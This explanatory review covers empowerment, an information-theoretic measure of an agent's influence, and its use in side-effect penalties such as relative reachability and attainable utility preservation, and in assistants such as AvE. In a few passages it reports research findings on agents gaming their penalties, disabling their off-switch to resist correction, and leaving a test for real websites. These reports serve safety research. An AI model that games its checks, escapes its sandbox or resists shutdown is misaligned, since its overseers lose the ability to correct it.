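# Empowerment as a signal for avoiding side effects and assisting humans

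## What empowerment measures and how to calculate it

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in 2005 with animals and robots in mind. AI safety researchers later took it up because it seemed to help with avoiding side effects and assisting humans.

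Designers can never fully specify what an AI system should pursue. The designer of a robot that carries boxes across a room cannot list every vase, cable and cat that the robot must not disturb, and the designer of an assistant cannot know everything its user may want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives some of the reasons: people act in ways that do not serve their own goals, do not always know those goals, and change them. Penalizing an agent's own empowerment is meant to discourage it from gaining influence that its task does not require, without a list of protected objects. Rewarding an assistant for its user's empowerment should lead it to widen the range of things the user can bring about, without having to guess which of them the user will choose.

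### The definition

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot and the vase are. An action is a move the agent can make, and the dynamics of the world determine how likely each next state is after each action. A reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and the agent is trained to make the total large.

Mutual information is how many bits knowing one quantity tells you, on average, about another. For an action A and a resulting state S, it is the difference between two uncertainties:

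I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The entropy H(S) is the uncertainty about the state before you know the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once you know it. If someone sets a light switch by tossing a coin, and the lamp always follows the switch, then knowing the switch's position removes one bit of uncertainty about the lamp, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the wire between them is cut, the mutual information is 0.

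Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treated an agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing a sequence of n actions, and the message arrives as whatever the agent senses n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ | s)

Empowerment in state s with horizon n is the maximum mutual information between the agent's sequence of n actions and the state at the end, taken over all probability distributions on the possible action sequences. The 2005 definition uses the agent's sensor reading where the formula uses the state, but the two agree when the agent can sense the whole state.

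Klyubin and his co-authors wanted a utility function that would suit any organism or robot, whatever its body, and that needed only local knowledge. Safety played no part in their proposal. Natural selection provides feedback mostly through death, which is sparse, and a creature that could sense how much control it had would get guidance sooner. In a companion paper, *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv gave three examples of things that matter because they open up options: the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank and the money in a person's bank account. Counting an agent's actions would not measure its control, since a hundred actions that all end the same way give it none.

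A simple example is an agent on a grid with five actions (four moves and staying put), a one-step horizon and no noise. Each action has one certain result, so H(S | A) is zero, and mutual information is highest when all reachable cells are equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable cells. In the middle of an open grid, it is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent in place, so only three cells are reachable and empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In a cell with walls on all four sides, every action leaves the agent in place, so empowerment is 0.

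Noise that makes actions fail 10% of the time can reduce an agent's empowerment by almost half. Suppose an agent has two actions, each of which produces its intended result 90% of the time and the other action's result 10% of the time. If both actions are equally likely, H(S) is 1 bit. Knowing the action still leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the result, so the empowerment is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit without noise.

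### What an agent could do and what it does

Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment measures what an agent could do. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a property of the state, the dynamics and the available actions, so it does not depend on the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions). Effective empowerment drops the maximum and uses the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour. Someone who can press either of two buttons with different results, but always presses the same one, has 1 bit of empowerment and 0 bits of effective empowerment.

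*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between empowerment and effective empowerment with a hiker. A hiker on a summit with trails down every side has high empowerment even while standing still. Effective empowerment comes from setting off down one trail or another. The paper traces the distinction to Philippe Capdepuy's doctoral thesis and criticizes recent work for not always observing it.

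Effective empowerment can never exceed empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses effective empowerment because an assistant can observe samples of what people do, but not of the best they could do. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses it for the same reason, as the version that is tractable to compute. The drawback, as the two-button example shows, is that a person with a fixed purpose who does the same thing every time scores as powerless.

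### Methods of calculation

In a small world without noise, a program can calculate empowerment by counting the states the agent can reach and taking the base-2 logarithm. On an open grid, an agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits.

Noise makes the outcomes of different actions overlap, so counting outcomes no longer works. The standard tool in this case is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe it in *Empowerment*, a review of the field's first years. The algorithm starts with all action sequences equally likely. For each sequence, it calculates how far the distribution of outcomes is from the average distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It then multiplies the sequence's probability by the exponential of that divergence, rescales the probabilities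 to sum to one, and repeats these steps. Each round gives more weight to sequences with distinctive outcomes. Once the estimate settles, the empowerment is the average of the divergences, weighted by the sequences' probabilities.

Assuming that all actions are equally likely avoids the search for the maximising distribution, but it can underestimate empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with a hundred actions, ninety-nine of which have the same result. Under a uniform choice, the mutual information is less than a tenth of a bit, because the agent rarely chooses the odd action. The maximising distribution gives that action half of the weight and yields 1 bit, the correct value for an agent with two distinct options. The paper also gives an example with three states, one of which is a trap. From a state next to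 the trap, a uniform choice gives 1 bit over one step but only 0.19 bits over five, because most long sequences end in the trap, whereas the empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

Empowerment takes a lot of computation to calculate, which has held the field back. Five actions make 3,125 possible sequences over five steps and 9.8 million over ten. In Jung and colleagues' algorithm, the computation in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences, and the algorithm must be rerun for every state. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) still uses Blahut–Arimoto this way, with a separate optimisation problem for each state. The demonstrations in the 2012 paper had to run offline, which Salge and colleagues considered too slow for robots.

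In continuous worlds, empowerment can be infinite, because a noiseless sensor that reads a real number can carry unlimited information. Any finite value depends on how much noise the researcher assumes. Dividing continuous values into bins creates artefacts. If a program rounds positions to whole numbers, an agent that moves in steps of 0.2 appears to have more options at 1.5 than at 1.0, only because 1.5 is a rounding boundary. Jung and colleagues assumed Gaussian noise and estimated the integrals from random samples. Salge and colleagues described a much faster method that treats the link between actions and outcomes as roughly linear. *AvE* (2020), a method for training assistants, used a proxy that is quick to compute.

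For large worlds, researchers estimate a lower bound on the mutual information instead of calculating it exactly. They train a neural network to predict, from the outcome, which behaviour the agent chose. If the network predicts well, the outcome must carry information about the choice, so the network's average success gives the bound, known as a variational bound. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach furthest by replacing the fixed action sequences of the 2005 definition with "skills", which are ways of behaving that can react to events. One policy learns skills that a classifier can tell apart, which yields an estimate of the empowerment of the state where the skills begin. A second policy receives that estimate as its reward and moves towards states where it is high.

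Ji and colleagues tested the method in Craftax-Classic, a survival game similar to Minecraft, with 17 actions and 1,345 numbers in each observation. With empowerment as its only reward, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, against about 5.5 for the best earlier exploration method that used no external reward. It gathered wood, made tools, dodged zombies and, early in training, built a shelter of plants and crafting tables. No one had previously produced such behaviour with empowerment in an environment this large. The empowerment estimates are less trustworthy than the behaviour. In a simulated ant with 42 variables, one version of the classifier learned to detect tiny perturbations, so mutual information was high even though the ant did nothing meaningful. The researchers therefore also judged their agents by external measures, such as the ant's distance from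 the centre of its arena.

### Horizon, actions and variables

Empowerment needs no goal from the designer, but it does need several decisions, and each can change which states come out on top. The horizon is the most obvious. Klyubin and colleagues calculated the empowerment of every cell in a 10 × 10 maze at four horizons:

| Horizon (steps) | Lowest cell (bits) | Highest cell (bits) | Difference |
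|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3.70 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 3.46 | 5.52 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 6.41 | 1.91 |

With a one-step horizon, only walls that touch the agent's cell affect its empowerment, so an agent in a small closed room can score the same as one in an open field. If the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach all 100 cells from anywhere, every cell scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. A penalty or reward based on these equal values would not affect behaviour.

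The list of actions matters as much. On the open grid, an agent that can only stay put or step left has 1 bit of empowerment, while the five-action agent has 2.32 bits. Jung and colleagues simulated a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, with four moves plus "pick up" and "drop off". Over three steps, empowerment rose around the cell where a passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was aboard, around the destination, because the two extra actions had an effect there. Without those actions, neither cell would stand out.

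Empowerment also depends on which parts of the state are counted. If the open grid contains a box that the agent can push, and the state includes the box's position, five-step empowerment reaches a maximum of 7.79 bits near the box. If the state leaves out the box's position, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without a box. Ji and colleagues saw the same dependence in learned behaviour. Their ant walked to the middle of the arena, away from the walls, when all 42 variables counted, and to a ball when only the ball's position counted. In the survival game, they counted the inventory but left out health and hunger, since control over health includes the ability to damage it.

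These choices affect whether empowerment can stand in for unspecified goals. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues proved that in worlds with a finite number of states, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a goal that arrives later, if the possible goals favour no direction over another. Without that condition, an empowered state may offer no such ability, and in continuous worlds empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit shrinks towards zero. The condition on goals is a strong one for humans, whose wants are not spread evenly over all possible outcomes.

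### Whose influence counts

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, distinguish three channels to measure when a robot and a person are in the same room. The robot's own empowerment is measured from its actions to its sensors, the human's from the human's actions to the human's senses, and "transfer empowerment" from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. They proposed that a robot should act to raise all three, as a working substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves. Those laws depend on words like "harm", which no engineer knows how to define for a machine, whereas a program can at least calculate a channel capacity.

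The robot's own empowerment corresponds to self-protection. Salge and Polani report an earlier experiment in which a physical robot was told to follow a person while keeping its own empowerment high. The robot stayed away from walls and would not enter a narrow passage between them. In their own simulation, a safety device switched the robot off whenever it came too close to a person. Within that distance its empowerment was zero, so a robot that acted only to keep its own empowerment high would keep away from people.

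The human's empowerment corresponds to the law against harm. Salge and Polani simulated a laser beam that blocked a person's way but could not damage the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam and opened the path, and low when the robot stood right beside the person, in the way. The robot had an incentive to block the laser only when the person was near enough to want to pass.

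Transfer empowerment serves as a proxy for obedience. In the simulation with the safety switch, it was highest when the robot was in a ring around the person, where the person could stop or release it by stepping forward or back. In another simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it had a clear view, and the best positions were in sight of the person but outside the shutdown distance. When a robot responds reliably, the person can do more and can learn to steer it by gesture.

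For these simulated scenes, Salge and Polani calculated maps of empowerment for each position of the robot and used them to determine where it would go. But in related work with Christian Guckelsberger, the combined motives did drive an agent, a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game. In one scene, the companion and the player faced two enemies at once. The companion first escaped its own death, then killed the enemy that threatened the player, then dealt with its own attacker. Asimov's order of priority would have put the player first, but Salge and Polani defend the companion's choice because the player could survive a hit and kept a living helper. The companion also avoided standing in the player's line of fire until the programmers had it assume that the player meant well.

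They leave open how to weigh the motives against each other. Giving the human's empowerment strict priority would leave the other two with little influence, because some small gain for the human is nearly always available. They conjecture that with a long enough horizon the human's empowerment alone would be sufficient, since a person with a working, responsive robot has more options, but they did not test this. They also found that control over a shared thing is limited. The human gained influence over the robot's position in exactly the zone where the robot lost it. Their scenes have only one human, so they don't address whether one person's control might come at another's expense.

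## Using empowerment to penalise side effects

Salge and Polani wanted a robot to keep its own empowerment high, but a year earlier, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had proposed penalising empowerment in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They suggested subtracting the agent's empowerment from its reward, so that it avoids positions of influence it does not need for its task. They wanted to prevent side effects, which are changes an AI system makes to its surroundings that its task did not require and its reward did not cover. In their example, a cleaning robot carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. They would prefer the robot to leave the bucket outside, even if it would never have used the water in that room.

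Most later proposals take the form of an impact penalty, a term subtracted from an agent's reward in proportion to how far it has changed its surroundings:

total reward = task reward − β · d(s, s′)

Here s is the present state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the change between them, and β is the weight of the penalty. The designer has to choose d, s′ and β. The 2016 proposal is simpler because it has no baseline and just penalises the empowerment of the present state.

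### Minimising the agent's own empowerment

Amodei and colleagues did not expect the idea to work as it stood, for three reasons. First, a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the agent two options, pressing it or not, so it is worth one bit, the same as a light switch. Second, if someone nearby writes down everything the agent does, each sequence of actions leaves a different record. For an agent with five actions on an open grid, this record-keeping raises five-step empowerment from 5.93 bits to log₂ 3,125, or 11.61 bits, with almost no effect on the world. Third, the agent may break a vase to lose the option of breaking it later. If the agent could reach each final position with the vase either whole or broken, the vase adds one bit to its empowerment, and breaking the vase removes that bit from the penalty at every later step.

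The button and notebook examples show that empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes and ignores their size. A designer might accept such a crude measure, but the vase example is a worse problem because the penalty gives the agent an incentive to do damage. A similar problem would arise with Salge and Polani's safety device, which cut the robot's empowerment to zero near a person, if empowerment were penalised instead of rewarded. The robot would then have a reason to enter the shutdown zone and stay there.

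Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind agreed in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) that directly minimising empowerment would create perverse incentives. They suggested minimising only its irreversible or "destructive" component. One version would measure how many bits the agent's actions carry about the change in information, or in value, from the present state to a later one. This would penalise breaking things much more than ordinary movement. They did not develop the suggestion into a working penalty.

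Even a repaired version might make an agent less useful. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) provide indirect evidence in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They studied language model agents, programs that let a language model act over many turns. They estimated the agents' effective empowerment from text logs and compared it with their task performance. Removing the instructions to reason step by step lowered an agent's effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a text gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Across changes of this kind, and across different models, empowerment and reward rose and fell together.

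Empowerment and reward are less closely correlated in realistic settings. On three of the four sites in WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, the rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94, but Song and colleagues tested only four models there. They found no relationship on the fourth site, a shop, and the correlation over all four sites was 0.39. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, had high empowerment and low reward on the copy of Reddit because 40% of its runs left the test for real websites. In one domain of a customer-service benchmark, the weakest models scored highest on empowerment because their invalid commands produced a wide variety of error messages.

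A login task is the most informative example for judging an empowerment penalty. Song and colleagues changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones (the negative value comes from the approximation in the estimator). A penalty would therefore have discouraged the login, which the task required, as well as Qwen's unwanted excursions.

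These are correlations, and training an agent under the penalty would be a better test. Still, they suggest that penalising effective empowerment would usually reduce performance somewhat, since an agent could lower the penalty by acting less competently. Acting less competently would not lower a penalty on empowerment proper, which depends on what the agent could do, but that penalty would still apply to being logged in. Song and colleagues propose using their estimates to monitor agents. That seems a better use for them, because a sudden rise in estimated empowerment can prompt a person to check on the agent without giving the agent a reason to avoid useful actions.

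### Penalising a loss of empowerment

An agent rewarded for high empowerment, as Salge and Polani proposed, has no reason to break the vase, but it does have a reason to prevent changes that it did not cause and that have nothing to do with its task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) calls this interference and illustrates it with a small gridworld called Sushi. A conveyor belt carries a dish one cell to the right after every move the agent makes, and a hungry person at the end of the belt eats the dish. After that, the agent can't reach any state that contains the dish, so it should take the dish off the belt to keep those states available.

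Measuring the penalty against a baseline removes this incentive. The penalty would be the fall in the agent's empowerment relative to the state that would have resulted had it done nothing. The person eats the sushi in that state too, so the agent isn't penalised for allowing it. The penalty would still discourage breaking the vase, since that lowers empowerment.

Krakovna and colleagues rejected this penalty because empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach, not which ones. If the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, and it would receive no penalty when the vase then broke.

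Suppose a noiseless world has nine states. The agent can reach states 1 to 8 from the baseline state and states 2 to 9 from the present state, so it has gained state 9 but permanently lost state 1. Empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits in both cases. The loss of empowerment is therefore 0, even though state 1 might be the only one in which the vase is whole.

### Keeping track of which states are lost

Relative reachability, the alternative that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, compares the states one by one. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it cannot. A discounted version multiplies by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of the journey, so that distant states count for less. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set S:

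d_RR(s, s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

In the nine-state world, state 1 contributes 1, the gain of state 9 contributes 0, and the penalty is 1/9.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces reachable states with achievable goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions that have nothing to do with its task and penalise any change in how well it could pursue them. If Vᵢ(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s under auxiliary function i, and there are N such functions, the measure is:

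d_AUP(s, s′) = (1/N) · Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|

Suppose AUP uses one auxiliary function per state, each giving a reward of 1 for reaching that state. The penalty in the nine-state world is then 2/9, because AUP counts gaining access to state 9 as well as losing access to state 1.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals, as well as losses, to discourage it from disabling its off-switch. An agent that disables the switch can pursue nearly every goal better than one that someone has switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it from resisting correction. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hold the agent back from changes that people want.

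One of Turner's two further objections to empowerment, made in the 2019 paper, is that it is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding", meaning that it depends on how the designer describes the agent's moves. If the designer treats each pair of moves as a single action, the one-step empowerment of the five-action agent on an open grid rises from 2.32 bits to 3.70 bits (log₂ 13).

The other objection concerns the horizon, which the designer has to choose arbitrarily. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) describes a world where empowerment takes one value for even horizons and another for odd ones, so it never converges as the horizon grows. He also compares two worlds that have equal empowerment at every horizon, even though the agent can choose an intermediate state and a later state independently in only one of them. Empowerment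 doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on where the agent ends up. Turner allows that a version based on whole trajectories might fix this, but prefers to measure power by the average reward an agent could obtain over many possible goals.

### Choosing the baseline

Relative reachability and AUP both need a baseline, and a poorly chosen one can cause the harm that the penalty was meant to prevent. The starting state is the obvious choice, and it works if the agent is the only source of change. In the Sushi world, a person also changes things by eating a dish that was there at the start. The agent is penalised once the dish is gone, so it interferes to stop the person from eating it.

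The inaction baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. Using it stops interference but can cause what Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their Vase world, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent incurs a penalty at every step. The agent therefore scores highest by taking the vase off, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt.

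Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares the agent's last action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, and the agent has no further penalty to avoid. Comparing the two immediately after the action would miss delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent places it on the belt. The agent therefore uses a world model to project both cases forward, assuming it does nothing from then on.

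Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines in the Sushi and Vase worlds and in a third, Box, where the quickest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner from which the agent can never retrieve it. Relative reachability and AUP gave the same pattern:

| Gridworld | Failure it tests for | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Interference | Fails | Passes | Passes |
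| Vase | Offsetting | Passes | Mostly fails | Passes |
| Box | Irreversible damage | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Relative reachability without discounting was the exception in the Vase world. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this version doesn't penalise it, and the agent has no penalty to offset. A simpler measure, based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state, failed in the Box world with every baseline. Any movement of the box makes an exact return impossible, so the agent received the maximum penalty whether it pushed the box into the corner or to a harmless spot. For the same reason, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases would be no larger than for breaking one.

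The stepwise baseline also has a flaw. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open a door to leave a house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The agent is penalised for this predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. One step later, the broken vase has become the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Under the older inaction baseline, which assumes the agent did nothing from the start, the door is shut and the vase is whole, so the agent would gain by closing the door. The paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline.

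Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both undo the agent's own effects. People want the agent to do the first but not the second, and a baseline alone does not distinguish between them. "Doing nothing" may not be a sensible default either. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the stepwise baseline would not penalise the agent for spilling coffee over the seats.

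The 2020 paper defines interference precisely. An agent has an incentive to interfere if some behaviour scores better than the baseline behaviour when the task reward is removed and only the term meant to prevent side effects remains. In the Sushi world, an agent rewarded for keeping possible future tasks achievable took the dish in every episode, but it never did so after Krakovna and colleagues removed the tasks that would have become impossible anyway. With a neural network estimating the values, interference fell from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

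### The off-switch and the auxiliary rewards

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. An AUP agent with a perfect model of the world and the stepwise baseline passed all five tests. Relative reachability, with an inaction baseline and a penalty on losses only, failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass if it used AUP's baseline and penalised gains as well, so the results are stronger evidence for those two choices than for AUP's use of goals instead of reachable states.

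A version of AUP that learned from experience, without a model, failed the off-switch test because it compared each action with only one step of inaction. Suppose the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, disabling the switch at the first step is worth 250. Doing nothing at that step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the second. The penalty is therefore 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. An agent that can project inaction several steps ahead finds the larger difference.

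Each trial used 30 random auxiliary rewards by default, though five were enough for good results in the crate world. If the abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, a designer would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect the crate. Turner and colleagues conclude that these abilities are correlated, so preserving a few arbitrary ones tends to preserve the one that matters. Because the worlds are so small, this evidence is suggestive at best. The gridworlds are now most useful as examples of how a penalty can fail.

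### Larger worlds and the penalty's weight

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside gridworlds, but AUP needs only one learned value function per auxiliary reward. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells. The side-effect score measured how much it disturbed green cells, which were not part of its reward. AUP used a single auxiliary reward, computed by a neural network that compressed the agent's observations into one number.

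AUP's side-effect scores in the four tasks were 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty. Its reward was higher in two tasks, about equal in one and lower in one. In the task where new cells appeared at random, AUP earned 111% of the unpenalised agent's reward with 39% of the side effects. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the static tasks, but it usually earned no reward in the task with random new cells. Turner and colleagues could not explain why one auxiliary reward worked well here and four or eight worked worse, the reverse of what they had found in the gridworlds. They also tested most of the agents in the same environments used for training.

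The last choice is the weight on the penalty. Turner and colleagues raised it gradually to 0.1 during training. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. In the 2019 gridworlds, no agent with a weight above 1 ended an episode by reaching its goal, because the penalty for doing so exceeded the reward. A designer can start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. For their main comparison, Krakovna and colleagues instead chose the weight that gave the best score on a measure of safe performance hidden from the agent. That is reasonable when comparing penalties, but a designer who had such a measure could train the agent on it directly.

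Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is running. They also replace AUP's value functions with arbitrary scores qᵢ, which can come from other language models. The penalty for action a is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action a₀:

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

After each step, the weight rises if the agent has caused more harm than a target rate allows, and otherwise falls. Overman and Bayati tested this on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. With a target of 10%, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 10.9% in one game, where the agent kept 91% of its reward, and from 30.0% to 8.2% in the other, where it kept 76%. They also compared the method with fixed-weight AUP in a gridworld where the number of animals the agent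 might harm changed with the seasons. At nearly equal violation rates of about 23%, the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one.

Calibration makes the weight much easier to choose, but it requires the designer to define harm again, and the 2016 proposal had tried to avoid listing kinds of harm. In the MACHIAVELLI games, each of the five scoring models had instructions to look for a particular kind of wrong, such as dishonesty or unfairness. The default action was the one with the fewest violations, and the weight could adjust only because another model reported violations after every step.

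## Training an assistant to increase a person's empowerment

An impact penalty limits the harm an agent does, but an assistant also needs a reason to help. The usual approach is goal inference, in which the assistant uses a person's behaviour to estimate what they want, then acts on the estimate. It starts with a list of candidate goals and a probability for each. Whenever the person acts, it multiplies each goal's probability by how likely that action would be if the person had that goal, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

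Inferring a person's goal from a list of possible goals works well when the list is short and contains the true goal. If the true goal is missing, the probabilities still sum to one, so the assistant can become confident of a goal the person doesn't have. If the list is very long, many goals fit the person's first few steps equally well, and the assistant has to act before it can tell them apart. The calculation also needs a model of how people pursue their goals. The standard model assumes that people mostly choose good actions and sometimes make random mistakes, but real mistakes are often systematic.

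### Assistance without a list of goals

*AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"), by Yuqing Du and colleagues, does without the list. The assistant's reward is:

R(sₐ, sₕ) = R_original(sₐ, sₕ) + c_emp · E_human(sₕ)

Here sₐ and sₕ are the states of the assistant and the person. The first term is the ordinary reward, for things like avoiding collisions. The second is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, weighted by the coefficient c_emp.

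Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that operates four doors for a person who wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer the person's goal wrongly guesses B and opens only that door. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening the other two would not increase the person's empowerment, because door A is too small for them and door D leads to the same place as C. The person still does the walking, which Du and colleagues consider an advantage. Even a robot that knew the goal would have to decide how much to do itself. For example, it could clear a blocked hallway or carry the person down it.

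They compared the two approaches in a gridworld where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can push the blocks and can see the person, but it can't see the goal. It estimates empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. Each condition had 100 trials with random goals:

| Assistant | Success, person in centre | Steps | Success, person in corner | Steps |
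|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.30 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.10 |

The step counts exclude failed trials, so the 2.27 steps in the third row describe only the half of the trials that succeeded. When the list is short and correct, goal inference is clearly better, because the empowerment assistant takes nearly twice as many steps from the centre.

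Goal inference fails in every case because the assistant is wrong or unsure about the goal and puts a block on top of it. The person walks up to the block and waits. Since the person no longer moves, the assistant gets no new evidence, and the trial times out at 1,000 steps. An assistant that switched to maximising empowerment at that point would move the block, because it removes one of the person's options. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods for this reason.

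A real person would probably complain or point, so this failure would be less permanent than it looks in the simulation. Goal inference has also improved since 2020. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) helps people steer a robot remotely by using a particle filter, which keeps a changing sample of guesses and weights each by how well it fits the evidence. Eleven of its twelve participants preferred this method to the alternatives, and the twelfth preferred steering without help. Participants complained that one rival method kept interrupting because it predicted the wrong goal, so the problem that motivated AvE still exists. But AvE's figures of 50% and 55% are weak evidence about the best current methods.

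### A cheap substitute for empowerment

Counting distinct end states isn't meaningful when positions are continuous, and exact methods are too slow for an assistant that must learn while someone is using it. Du and colleagues therefore replaced empowerment with the variance of the final states over a few random trajectories. If ten random sequences of actions end in widely scattered places, the assistant treats the starting state as empowering.

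Variance is a poor estimate of empowerment when something other than the person's actions causes the outcomes to vary. A raft tossed by waves may end up almost anywhere, so the variance is high even though its passenger controls nothing. Mutual information is I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A), and variance measures something like H(S) but ignores H(S | A). For the raft, the two entropies are equal, so the passenger's empowerment is zero.

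A reviewer of *AvE* made the same point using the example of a wheelchair that steers its occupant across a road. At a pedestrian crossing, nearly every trajectory ends safely on the other side. Jaywalking has many possible outcomes, so the substitute for empowerment could score it higher. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the same amount of noise in every state.

Where noise is not an issue, the substitute does reasonably well. For a pendulum, it gives the highest value to the upright position, as true empowerment does. In the gridworld, the assistant succeeded in 100% of trials from the centre and 99% from the corner, but the rougher measure made it slower, taking 6.71 and 8.79 steps respectively.

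### The Lunar Lander study

Du and colleagues then tested the substitute with people. In the game Lunar Lander, a player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. An AI copilot shared the controls and could override the player's input when it judged that input much worse than the best one. The copilot earned reward for landing at the right place. It couldn't see where that was, but it could see the player's last 20 inputs.

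Twenty participants practised alone for 25 rounds, then played 50 rounds with each of two copilots without knowing how they differed. Only one copilot's reward included the variance bonus, with a coefficient of 0.001. Because players improve with practice, the researchers balanced which copilot came first. The average landing rate was 17% without the bonus and 33% with it (standard deviations of 9 and 7 points, p < 0.0001).

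This is strong evidence that the bonus helped in this game, but it doesn't show that empowerment can replace goal inference. Both copilots earned reward for reaching the goal and could learn to guess the goal from the player's inputs, as the same reviewer pointed out. The bonus mainly made the lander slower and steadier, which suits a game where most attempts end in a crash.

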